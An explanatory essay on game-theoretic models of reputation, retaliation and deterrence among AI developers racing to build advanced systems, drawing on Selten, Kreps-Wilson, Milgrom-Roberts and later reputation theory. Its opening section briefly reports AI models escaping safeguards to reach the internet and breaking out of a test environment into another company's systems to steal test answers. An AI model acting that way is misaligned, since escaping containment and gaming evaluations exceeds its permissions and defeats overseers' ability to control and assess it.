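# Reputation and Deterrence Between AI Developers in a Race

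## The race, the temptation to cut corners, and what deterrence requires

In an AI race, companies or states compete to be first with the most capable artificial intelligence. A competitor can gain speed by cutting corners, which means developing or releasing AI with less safety work than it would do without rivals. Deterrence means keeping a rival from doing this by making it expect to lose more from retaliation than it would gain. Retaliation here includes any response that harms the rival, from matching its speed to exposing its conduct publicly. A developer that has retaliated before may acquire a reputation for it, so that others expect it to retaliate again. Whether such a reputation can restrain companies in a race depends first on what they stand to win and what they lose by being careful.

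Few companies compete at the front. When AI executives endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) referred to "the four biggest AI labs". The market they are competing for is very large. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was advertising a market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Safety work takes time that could go into winning that market. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve the model's security and its alignment (how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend), according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI had delayed training in September, after one of its models got round its safeguards and reached the internet. Both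 companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

A developer that cuts corners keeps the whole gain in speed but bears only part of the added risk, because the harm may fall on anyone. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, to steal the answers to the test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned that a more capable but no better aligned group of AI agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

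### The one-round game

Game theorists reduce this temptation to a game between two players. Each developer chooses, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or to cut corners. R, the reward, is what each gets if both hold back. T, the temptation, goes to a developer that cuts corners while its rival holds back, and the rival is left with S, the sucker's payoff. P, the punishment, is what each gets if both cut corners. With illustrative numbers, one developer's payoffs are these (its rival's mirror them):

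| | Rival holds back | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Developer cuts corners | T = 5 | P = 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, which requires T > R > P > S. Whatever the rival does, a developer gets a higher payoff by cutting corners. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival cuts corners too. Both developers reason this way and end up with 1 each, although they would have received 3 each if both had held back. The game's only equilibrium is for both to cut corners, meaning that this is the only pair of strategies where neither developer can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

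In an assurance game, R is larger than T, so a developer that is sure its rival will hold back prefers to hold back as well. But P is still larger than S, so a developer that expects its rival to race will race too. Joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, and which one the developers reach depends on their beliefs about each other.

The same race can be a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, depending on how dangerous the players think it is. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows this with a model of two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could stand in for human thinking at most tasks of economic or military importance. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates,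 the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the shared danger. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (½ − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and an assurance game if it is smaller. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = ¼, the gain is 2. With c = 1, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 3, they are 5, 6, 3 and 1, so neither country wants to accelerate if its rival holds back.

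The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a less hopeful case. Its payoffs for a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. P is larger than R, an ordering called Deadlock, so two reckless players do better in a round than two careful ones. The only disadvantage of recklessness is the risk of disaster, which builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always careful expect a total of 59 points each, while two who are always reckless expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Joint restraint is therefore the better outcome only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%.

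Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the AI companies' situation the "classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer if all slow down while any company that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance game equally well, since the lone cautious player does worst in both. The games differ in what a company would do if it were certain that the others were holding back, and public statements are poor evidence of that. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for a coordinated slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A player in an assurance game would sign such a request sincerely, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to sign, because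 it gains from its rivals' restraint whether or not it intends to join them.

Deterrence requires more if the race is a prisoner's dilemma than if it is an assurance game. In an assurance game, a developer mostly has to convince its rivals that it will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, something must also make developers lose more than they gain by defecting (breaking a shared standard of restraint, whether they agreed on it or merely expected it).

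### The grim-trigger condition

Repetition can supply that cost. Suppose the two developers play the prisoner's dilemma round after round, with no known last round, and each follows the grim trigger: hold back until the rival defects once, then race for good. Each values the next round's payoff at δ times this round's, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Holding back for ever is worth

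R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

Defecting brings T once and P in every round after that:

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. A developer with a discount factor of 0.6 gets 7.5 from restraint and 6.5 from defection, so it holds back. At 0.4, it gets 5 from restraint and about 5.7 from defection, so it defects.

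A bigger prize or a milder punishment makes restraint harder. If T rises from 5 to 21, for example, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In a Deadlock game, where P is larger than R, the threshold is above 1 and no amount of patience is enough, because the rival prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint and a threat to race for ever does not deter it. S does not appear in the condition, but it affects whether the threat is believable. Because P is larger than S, a developer whose rival has started racing permanently does better by racing than by holding back alone, so it has reason to carry out the threat.

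Deterrence depends heavily on the assumption that there is no known last round. If both sides know which round is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, so both defect. Restraint in the round before then earns nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An AI race may well end, though nobody knows when. Abraham and colleagues therefore let AGI arrive by chance in any round and stop the game when it does. If arrival in any given round is unlikely enough, the grim trigger can sustain restraint, provided that the countries earn more before AGI arrives by both holding back than by both accelerating. AI companies may not meet that condition, since holding back saves them money but also delays the products they sell. If AGI seems close, the size of the prize matters more and restraint is harder to sustain, because a developer that expects the race to end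 within a year has little time left in which others could punish it.

### Threat and assurance

Under the grim trigger, each player knows the other's strategy, but real developers have to guess at it. Deterrence between them requires four things. A developer must detect a rival's defection quickly, because a long detection lag (the time before others learn of the defection) lets the rival keep collecting T. Retaliation must hurt the rival, the rival must expect it before acting, and a rival that holds back must not be punished.

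Deterrence depends on assurance, the rival's belief that it will not be punished if it holds back, as much as on the threat itself. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat works by giving someone a choice. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it comes with a promise not to shoot someone who stops. Schelling also describes a parent's vague threat of anger, which lost all its force when another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already." In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he adds that the adversary has to understand which conduct will bring harm and which will avoid it.

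Both halves are hard for AI developers to state clearly, because there is no border to cross. A company can shorten its testing by a few days, then by a few more. Schelling described how such "salami tactics" wear down a commitment when no single step seems worth a fight, and he thought a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable might discourage them. Timing is also a problem. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps someone from starting, from compellence, which makes someone act, and he noted that getting an opponent to stop what it is already doing is much like compellence. Compellence needs a deadline and some idea of how much compliance is enough, and its assurances are harder to demonstrate in advance. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down in a race already under way is trying to compel them. It can deter them, in the strict sense, only once they are keeping to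 some standard of restraint.

### Three reputations that are easy to confuse

To deter rivals, a developer needs a reputation for conditional retaliation, meaning that rivals believe it will hold back if they do and retaliate if they do not.

A reputation for being careful is a belief that the developer does its safety work whatever others do. It can influence rivals without a threat. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then became much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible. A rival that sees Anthropic delay a model learns that Anthropic is cautious, but not what Anthropic would do if the rival pressed ahead. In the prisoner's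 dilemma above, a rival facing a developer that always holds back can cut corners and collect 5 in every round.

A reputation for racing whatever others do destroys deterrence, though it may look like toughness. The rival now chooses between S and P instead of R and T, and P is larger. With the numbers above, it gets 0 in each round for holding back and 1 for racing, however patient it is. The same holds in an assurance game, so even a rival that would have liked to hold back will race. In Schelling's military parallel, an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner.

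Even a suspicion that the developer will race regardless can lead the rival to race. Suppose the rival's discount factor is 0.6, and it believes the developer will race regardless with probability q and otherwise follow the grim trigger. If the developer follows the grim trigger, the rival gets 1 more from holding back than from racing (7.5 against 6.5). If the developer races regardless, the rival loses P − S, also 1, by holding back in the first round. The rival therefore holds back only if q is at most one half.

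A similar belief shapes policy between states. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei's September essay assumes that China will not stop, and so turns to export controls on chips. If a rival will race regardless, restricting what it needs to race is one of the few options left.

### The kinds of retaliation

A developer that sees a rival defect has roughly four answers open to it.

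- It can match the rival's speed by cutting its own safety work, which takes away the lead the rival hoped to gain.
- It can withdraw cooperation, for instance by no longer sharing safety research or warnings about attacks, or by shutting the rival out of joint projects.
- It can expose the rival in public, so that customers, recruits and investors learn what it did.
- It can call in a government or a court, through a complaint to a regulator or a lawsuit.

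The grim trigger responds to a rival by matching its speed, which is the response most likely to raise the shared risk. How much the risk rises depends on where the danger comes from. Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country creates the full danger, so a second adds nothing, though they grant that the game would change if it did. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the chance of disaster depends on how far the more advanced of two firms has run ahead of what safety research can handle. A firm that speeds up in response to its rival therefore raises that chance only if it overtakes the rival. Disaster in this model ends both firms' profits, so a firm that overtakes as punishment also puts its own profits at risk.

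A developer that punishes a rival by withdrawing cooperation loses whatever it was getting in return, and if it withholds a safety finding, the common risk also rises. It gives up little by exposing the rival publicly, and exposure does not speed up the race, but it needs evidence and invites the rival to do the same. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with the access of an employee, would produce some of that evidence. Calling in a government can hurt a rival most. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a regulator able to block the release of a model that is too dangerous. Such a regulator would bind both the company that complained and its rival.

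A rival will also find some of these responses more believable than others. Once a rival is racing permanently, matching its speed is in the developer's interest, so the rival can expect it without knowing anything about the developer's past. Exposing the rival, suing it or ending a partnership with it may hurt the developer more in the short term than letting the matter go. A rival will expect those responses only if it thinks the developer cares about what other companies will conclude from its conduct.

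## How a reputation for retaliation deters: the theory

In the 1970s and 1980s, economists asked whether a large firm could deter competitors by retaliating with price wars that lose it money. They concluded that such retaliation can deter, but only while enough challenges lie ahead to justify the losses.

### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten set out the problem in 1978. A chain store has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If it opens, the chain either gives way and shares the market or fights by cutting prices. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs for each town, where a is greater than 1 and b lies between 0 and 1:

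| | Chain store | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | a | 0 |
| Competitor enters, chain gives way | 0 | b |
| Competitor enters, chain fights | −1 | b − 1 |

With a single town, the chain's threat to fight is not credible. Once the competitor has opened its shop, the chain gets 0 by giving way and −1 by fighting, so it gives way. The competitor foresees this and enters. Selten showed that even with twenty towns, the chain cannot deter later competitors by fighting the first few if everyone knows the payoffs. In the last town the chain has nobody left to deter, so it gives way whatever it did before, and the last competitor enters. In the nineteenth town the chain's only reason to fight would be to deter the last competitor, who will enter anyway, so the chain gives way there too. The same argument applies to the eighteenth town and every earlier one, so no competitor is deterred.

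A known last round eliminates restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the same way. Selten's result counts as a paradox because few people would act on it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9* of an MIT game theory course, imagines a thousand competitors, the first hundred of whom all entered and met a price war. By Selten's logic, the next one should still enter and expect no price war.

The backward reasoning cannot start without a known last town. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) shows that a patient chain facing an endless series of competitors can deter them all by fighting every entry, even if everyone knows that fighting is costly. But it is also an equilibrium for the chain never to fight and everyone to enter. There are countless other equilibria, including some in which the chain concedes towns at regular intervals and defends the rest.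 An open-ended race therefore makes deterrence possible but gives rivals no particular reason to expect it.

### A small doubt about the punisher

Both 1982 papers supply that reason by making competitors slightly unsure about the chain. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the chain has a small probability p of being tough, meaning that it would rather fight than give way. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, fighting always costs the chain money, but competitors suspect that it follows a fixed rule of fighting every entrant. In both models, competitors think they may be facing a commitment type, a player that always follows one rule, even at a loss. An ordinary chain can then gain by imitating that type. If it gives way even once, competitors learn that it is ordinary, and every later one enters.

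We can work out how much protection this gives by reasoning backward from the last round. A challenger that expects a fight with probability f gets b − f on average from entering and 0 from staying out, so it enters if f is less than b. In the last round only the tough type fights, so f equals p and the challenger enters if p is less than b.

Now suppose that two challenges are left and p is less than b. If an ordinary chain always fought here, a fight would tell the last challenger nothing, and that challenger would enter anyway. If it never fought, a fight would prove it tough, which would make fighting worthwhile. In equilibrium it fights just often enough for a fight to raise the last challenger's belief to exactly b. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is p/f. Setting this equal to b gives f = p/b, so the challenger enters if p/b is less than b, or in other words if p is less than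 b². Repeating the step gives the general rule:

With n challenges left, the challenger stays out if p > bⁿ and enters if p < bⁿ.

With b = 0.5, a 1% chance that the chain is tough, and ten challenges in total, the threshold is 0.1% with ten challenges left, 0.8% with seven left and 1.6% with six left. The first four challengers therefore stay out, and the fifth, who has six challenges left counting its own, enters. The chain fights it with a 32% chance. If the chain fights, the belief that it is tough rises from 1% to 3.1%, which leaves the next challenger indifferent between entering and staying out. If the chain gives way, the belief falls to zero and all remaining challengers enter.

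The length of this unprotected stretch does not depend on the total number of challenges. With the same numbers, the chain deters the first 94 of a hundred challengers but none of six.

### What the rule implies for a race

In an AI race, the challenges are a rival's successive decisions to cut corners, such as whether to shorten the tests before each release. Kreps and Wilson found that it makes no difference if a single rival makes all the challenges, as long as its payoffs are known. The number b compares what the rival gains from an unanswered defection with what it loses from a punished one. It is 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0.9 if the gain is nine times the loss. The rule leaves this many challenges unprotected at the end:

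| Chance that the punisher is tough | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| 1% | 2 | 6 | 43 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 9 | 65 |

A stronger reputation helps, but the severity of the punishment matters more. If a rival would gain nine times as much from going unpunished as it would lose from being punished, a 10% chance of facing a tough developer deters it only while 22 or more decisions remain. If b is greater than 1, the rival profits from cutting corners even when punished, so no reputation will deter it.

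A developer therefore gains little from protecting its reputation when few decisions remain in the race. Suppose a rival decides once a quarter whether to cut corners, and everyone expects the race to end in two years. With b = 0.5 and a 1% chance of toughness, the developer deters the first two of eight decisions. If the rival instead makes a smaller decision every month, the developer deters the first eighteen of twenty-four. Kreps and Wilson show that deterrence depends on the number of remaining occasions to prove toughness, even if each has lower stakes. This partly answers Schelling's worry about salami tactics, because a series of small breaches also gives a developer more chances to show that it will retaliate, provided that it sees each one and can respond without losing too much.

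How much a developer will pay to retaliate also has a limit. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, call the value of one deterred challenge 1, and let h be the share of challenges that would come even if retaliation were certain. With a discount factor δ, the most that an ordinary punisher will pay for one act of retaliation, however long the horizon, is

δ(1 − h) / (1 − δ(1 − h)).

At δ = 0.9, this is 9 if certain retaliation would stop every rival, but only about 0.8 if half of the challenges would come regardless. It also falls quickly as the developer gives less weight to the future, to 1 at δ = 0.5, even if every rival can be deterred. A developer that thinks the race is nearly over, or that some rivals will race whatever it does, has much less reason to start a fight that would hurt it too.

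Milgrom and Roberts also allow for a chain that never fights, which makes an early challenge more likely. A developer that has never retaliated should likewise expect an early challenge. Once it has fought, it seldom has to fight again until the end is near, so an absence of visible retaliation can mean either that deterrence is working or that nobody has tested the developer.

A developer can also deter a rival that knows the developer would rather not fight. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two challengers, where fighting the first lowers the incumbent's payoff by 0.2 and deterring the second raises it by 1. The first challenger knows that the incumbent would rather not fight, but the incumbent is unsure whether the second knows this too, and thinks a fight has an even chance of keeping the second out. Fighting would then raise the incumbent's payoff by 0.3 on average, so the incumbent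 would fight, and the first challenger stays out. Among a few AI developers that watch one another, a developer may likewise retaliate against one rival mainly to deter the others.

### Where the doubt comes from

These results depend on what the rivals suspect. A small chance that the chain always gives way would not deter anyone. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result from such a game by picking the right small doubt. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) objects that commitment types may not correspond to anyone with reasonable goals. It also objects that these types keep following their rule even when the payoffs change, although an ordinary player's behaviour depends heavily on how the theorist assumes the types behave.

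This doubt is easier to justify when the player is a company. Milgrom and Roberts point out that a firm is a group of people with different preferences, so it need not act as if it maximises one quantity. It may also have committed itself in advance, or be playing a larger game that outsiders cannot see. A rival could reasonably think there is a 1% chance that an AI developer will expose every breach it finds because its founders or staff insist on it. It is harder to believe that a developer would race recklessly after every breach, since it would have to put punishment above its own safety.

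In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) prove a result that depends less on which doubt about the long-lived player's type the modeller chooses. In their model, one long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and cares only about that round. The long-lived player's Stackelberg action is the one it would most like to be publicly committed to, which in the chain-store game is fighting every entrant. If the opponents give any positive probability to a type that always takes this action, then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient player gets nearly as much as if it really were committed. This holds however many other types the opponents also consider possible.

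The proof works by counting how many times a competitor can enter and be fought. Suppose the chain always fights, and b is 0.5. A competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half. When the chain then fights, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that it is the type that always fights. If that probability starts at 1%, it can double six times, to 64%, but a seventh doubling would take it above 100%. The chain therefore has to fight at most six times, however long the game lasts. In general, it has to fight at most log μ / log x times, where μ is the initial probability that the chain is the type that always fights and x is the probability of a fight above which a competitor stays out.

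Patience matters because the fights may all come at the beginning. If a is 2, the worst case is six rounds at −1 followed by 2 in every later round. That is worth an average of 1.82 per round at a discount factor of 0.99, 0.59 at 0.9, and −0.95 at 0.5, which is worse than never fighting. The maximum number of fights rises slowly as the initial reputation weakens. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, where staying out is worth three quarters as much as entering unopposed, there are at most four fights if the initial doubt is one in a thousand and at most fourteen if it is one in a billion.

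### A rival that is patient too

The theorem fits the leading AI developers poorly, because they face the same few rivals repeatedly and those rivals also plan ahead. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) draws the general lesson from this literature that a player's patience helps it build a reputation, but a patient opponent undermines that effort.

Wolitzky explains why a long-lived rival may refuse to change course however many times a developer has retaliated. If the developer punishes it in every round, the rival learns that punishment will continue while it keeps cutting corners, but not what would happen if it stopped. It may suspect that the developer would go on punishing it, or would do something worse. This suspicion would not matter to a one-time opponent, which does not care about later rounds. The problem is again one of assurance. Levine and Fudenberg raise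 the related difficulty that different strategies can look the same when players move in turn. While everyone is racing, rivals cannot tell a developer that would hold back if they did from one that would race regardless.

Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, found a class of games in which a player much more patient than its long-lived opponent still gets its commitment payoff. In these games, the strategy the patient player would most like to commit to holds the opponent to its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff anyone can force on it when it responds as well as it can. The opponent gives in because it cannot be forced any lower. The chain-store game belongs to this class because a competitor that stays out gets 0, and the chain cannot push it below that.

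Schmidt's guarantee does not cover a developer trying to secure mutual restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a rival can always get at least 1 by cutting corners. A developer known for conditional retaliation offers the rival 3 for holding back, but the rival has to trust that it will keep getting 3. Only a reputation for racing whatever the rival does would hold the rival down to 1, and that reputation would not deter the rival from cutting corners.

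If the two players are equally patient, the guarantee weakens further. A more patient developer is willing to demonstrate its resolve for longer, but an equally patient rival also needs more convincing before it changes course. Wolitzky describes an extreme example from Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas (1997). Two players each get 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to B. If commitment is unlikely enough and both players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which each gets almost nothing, even though their interests agree completely and either could try to bring about the good outcome by repeatedly choosing B. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* notes that the known positive results for equally patient players require a strict form of Schmidt's condition.

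Reputation may still work between such players, but the theory no longer rules out equilibria in which it fails. It is more likely to work if the rival thinks the developer might be a type that punishes it specifically for failing to comply. According to Wolitzky, a patient rival who believes this eventually complies. Some noise in what the players observe can also help, because accidents reveal how the developer responds to conduct that the rival would not otherwise have tried, but noise also wears reputations down over time. The original theorem fits best where a large developer faces a series of newcomers, each deciding once whether to launch a product with less testing. No similar result guarantees that a reputation for retaliation will benefit the few companies at the front of the race.

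### When both sides want to look tough

A rival may have a reputation of its own to protect. Kreps and Wilson let the incumbent suspect that its challenger is also tough, meaning that it gains from entering even if the incumbent fights. An ordinary challenger then has a reason to keep entering, because the incumbent may come to think it is tough and give up. The result is a war of attrition, in which both sides lose while the fight lasts and each hopes that the other will give in first, showing that it is ordinary.

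The outcome depends on the two starting reputations and on how much each side gains from winning compared with what the fight costs it. Let p be the chance that the developer is tough and r the chance that its rival is. In the continuous-time version of the model, the two sides are evenly matched when

r = p^c, where c = b / ((1 − b)a).

With a = 2 and b = 0.5, c is 0.5, so a developer with a 1% reputation is evenly matched with a rival whose reputation is 10%. The developer can afford the weaker reputation because winning is worth more to it, relative to the cost of fighting. The value of its reputation then changes sharply with its rival's:

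| Chance that the rival is tough | What an ordinary developer expects | What an ordinary rival expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% of the value of full deterrence | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 75% of the value of unopposed defection |

In the top row, an ordinary rival usually backs down at once. In the middle row, the expected losses from fighting cancel out everything either side could expect to win. In the bottom row, the developer has the same reputation as in the top row, but that reputation is worth nothing because the rival's is too strong.

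In a race among a few prominent companies, retaliation may fail to stop a company from cutting corners even when it makes doing so unprofitable. The company's investors, staff and other rivals will draw conclusions from whether it backs down, and stopping would show them that pressure works.

### Retaliation that endangers everyone, and a prize that ends the race

A developer that retaliates by racing may endanger everyone, whereas a price war hurts only the firms in it, and they survive to compete again. The added danger makes retaliation worse for the rival, which lowers b and should strengthen deterrence. But it also makes retaliation worse for the developer, and the rival knows this. The threat can therefore be very frightening and still fail because the rival does not believe it. Exposure and lawsuits avoid this problem because the harm they do to the developer does not grow with the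 danger of the technology.

The race may also end before a developer has gained enough from its reputation to justify building it, because a rival wins outright or a disaster stops everyone. Luo (2024), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies games in which the players' own actions affect the chance that play ends for good. Reputation can then be worthless even to a perfectly patient player, because play may end before the benefits arrive.

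In Luo's version of the chain-store game, whether fighting is worthwhile depends on the incumbent's chances of survival. The incumbent gets 2 in a round without entry, 1 if it gives way and 0 if it fights, and it collects a round's payoff only if it survives the round. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each round without entry and a 50% chance of surviving each round in which it gives way, deterring all future entry is worth 18 in total, and giving way from now on is worth 1. If one fight is enough to deter everyone afterward, fighting is worthwhile as long as the incumbent has more than about a 6% chance of surviving it. But if the chance of surviving a round without entry is also only 50%, deterrence is worth just 2, and the incumbent would need a better than even chance of surviving the fight. Luo assumes that a fight is never safer than a round without entry, so fighting cannot be worthwhile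 in this second case.

A developer that expects many more rounds can thus benefit from even quite dangerous retaliation, while one that thinks the next model may decide the race has no reason to retaliate for the sake of its reputation. Even when fighting would be worthwhile, Luo finds equilibria in which reputation fails. To exclude them, Luo has to assume that challengers always act the same way when they hold the same belief about the incumbent. Luo's challengers also play only once, so the result does not cover the further difficulties that a patient rival creates.

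## How a reputation for retaliation wears out: the theory

In Kreps and Wilson's model, competitors see how the chain store responds to each entrant, so it loses its whole reputation as soon as it gives way instead of starting a price war. AI developers often cannot tell whether a rival broke a standard or whether anyone punished it. A developer that stays silent after a suspected breach therefore loses only part of its reputation.

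### What rivals conclude from silence

Suppose rivals think it 50% likely that a developer is a retaliator, meaning that it answers breaches even at a cost to itself. They then suspect some company of breaking a safety standard, and they see no answer from the developer. If the developer is a retaliator, this happens in 30% of suspected cases, because the suspicion may be wrong or the answer may be private. If it is not, this happens in 90% of cases. (In the other 10%, it does something for its own reasons that looks like an answer.) By Bayes' rule, the belief that the developer is a retaliator falls to

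(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25.

A second case without a visible answer lowers the belief to 10%, and a third lowers it to less than 4%.

A visible answer changes the belief that a developer is a retaliator more than a silence does. A retaliator is seven times as likely as a non-retaliator to answer visibly (70% against 10%), while a non-retaliator is only three times as likely as a retaliator to stay silent (90% against 30%). A visible answer after two silences raises the belief from 10% to 44%. With these numbers, a developer can keep its reputation roughly steady by visibly answering about 36% of suspected breaches.

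A developer with an excellent reputation for retaliation loses very little of it by staying silent once. If rivals are 99% sure it is a retaliator, one silence lowers their belief only to 97%. The next four lower it to 92%, 79%, 55% and 29%. The developer may at first find each breach too minor to fight over, and later find that its rivals no longer expect it to fight.

### Why imitation cannot last

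The 36% figure is based on the assumption that rivals have a fixed idea of how a non-retaliator behaves and never suspect one of imitating a retaliator. *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of the field by Mailath and Samuelson (2013), describes a model with such opponents, in which an ordinary player can keep its reputation forever by behaving well just often enough.

Rivals that allow for imitation are harder to mislead. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that an ordinary player's reputation for behaviour it would not otherwise choose must eventually disappear if others see its conduct only through noise. In their basic model, a long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once. The player is either ordinary or a commitment type that always acts in the same way. The theorem has three conditions:

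- Any signal can follow any action, so no single observation proves what the player did.
- Opponents who see enough signals can work out from their frequencies how the player has been acting.
- Opponents have a single best response to the committed behaviour, and an ordinary player facing that response would do better in the current round by acting differently.

Under these conditions, if the player is ordinary, its opponents' belief that it is committed falls to zero in every equilibrium, with probability one.

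The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that opponents never rule out the committed type, even after an unlimited number of signals. The two types must then produce the same signals, so opponents expect an ordinary player to act just as a committed one would. They respond as they would to a committed player, and the latest signal hardly affects what they do. But an ordinary player then has no reason to keep giving up short-term gains to imitate the committed type, so it stops, and opponents eventually notice the difference in the signals.

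Noise matters because it lets an ordinary player lapse once without revealing itself. If opponents saw every action, a single lapse would reveal it, and the fear of this could keep it retaliating for ever. The theorem can apply even when everyone sees everything, if the committed type itself retaliates against only, say, three quarters of breaches, because one failure to retaliate then doesn't prove that the developer is ordinary.

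Cripps and colleagues extend the result to patient opponents and to commitment types with more complicated rules, under some technical restrictions. The result still holds only for rules that an ordinary player would not want to follow in the long run. A developer can therefore keep a reputation for racing against any rival that starts racing permanently, since it would do so anyway. A reputation for suing rivals at a loss will wear out unless the developer has another reason to sue.

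The theorem does not give a date by which the reputation will be gone. In the example above, a developer with a 99% reputation could let four suspected breaches pass, and rivals would still think it more likely than not to be a retaliator. If few such cases arise before the race ends, its reputation may never wear out. A reputation that eventually wears out can still bring large benefits early on. In one of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, a sufficiently patient firm averages at least 1.75 per round if customers think it might be committed to high quality, and only 1 if they know it is not. Yet in some equilibria, the firm that customers think might be committed is almost certain to end up with 1 in every round. Its good rounds come first and make up most of the value it expects at the start.

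Rivals may also learn about a developer from sources other than its responses to breaches, such as court testimony or former employees. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model in which everyone receives such a hint every round. If each hint points to the player's true type more than about 78% of the time, the theory no longer guarantees any benefit from reputation, even for a very patient player. Below that level, the guaranteed benefit grows as the hints become less reliable.

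### New leaders, owners and policies

A lost reputation can recover if rivals think the player may have changed. *Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) models a government that is either trustworthy or an opportunist tempted to confiscate everything its citizens produce. In each period there is a small chance that a government of the other type replaces it without citizens seeing it. After a confiscation, citizens know they were dealing with an opportunist, but they cannot be sure they still are. Their trust returns gradually if no further confiscation follows. An opportunist confiscates at unpredictable times, and governments that have betrayed their citizens recently are more likely to do so again.

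Mailath and Samuelson's survey gives a simplified version with a firm and its customers. Suppose the firm has a 10% chance of being replaced each round, and half of all replacements are committed to high quality. After the firm cheats, customers think there is a 5% chance that the next round's firm is committed. One good round raises this to 14%, a second to 30% and a third to 59%. Once the belief passes 50%, an ordinary firm cheats again.

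A developer that has let breaches pass could similarly rebuild its reputation by retaliating against the next few, which would give rivals reason to think its policy might have changed. But unlike a firm, which can demonstrate quality in every round, a developer can demonstrate retaliation only when someone commits a breach. If nobody does, a good reputation fades because rivals can't rule out that the policy has changed unseen. Suppose rivals are 80% sure that a developer will retaliate, but each year there is a 10% chance that it quietly adopts a new policy, and only one in five new policies involves retaliation. Their confidence falls to 74% after one year without a breach and to about 55% after five.

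All of these models assume that outsiders do not see the replacement, which fits a quiet change of policy better than a change of chief executive. When a company announces a new chief executive, rivals can reassess it immediately. If they think the policy depended on the person, and one in five successors would retaliate, their belief that the company would retaliate drops from 80% to 20% at once. If they think the policy belongs to the company, that belief may hardly change. Historians and political scientists have studied whether the reputations of states likewise depend on their leaders.

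A change of owner has a different effect, because the buyer may keep the company's name. In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001), firms occasionally leave the market, and competent and inept newcomers compete to take over their reputations. Customers cannot see who now owns the name, so competent firms work hard to show that they are not inept. If customers knew that ownership never changed, they would eventually become so sure of a competent firm that one bad result would barely affect their opinion, and the firm would stop working hard. A developer may likewise have more reason to retaliate if its rivals suspect that a new owner has made it less willing to.

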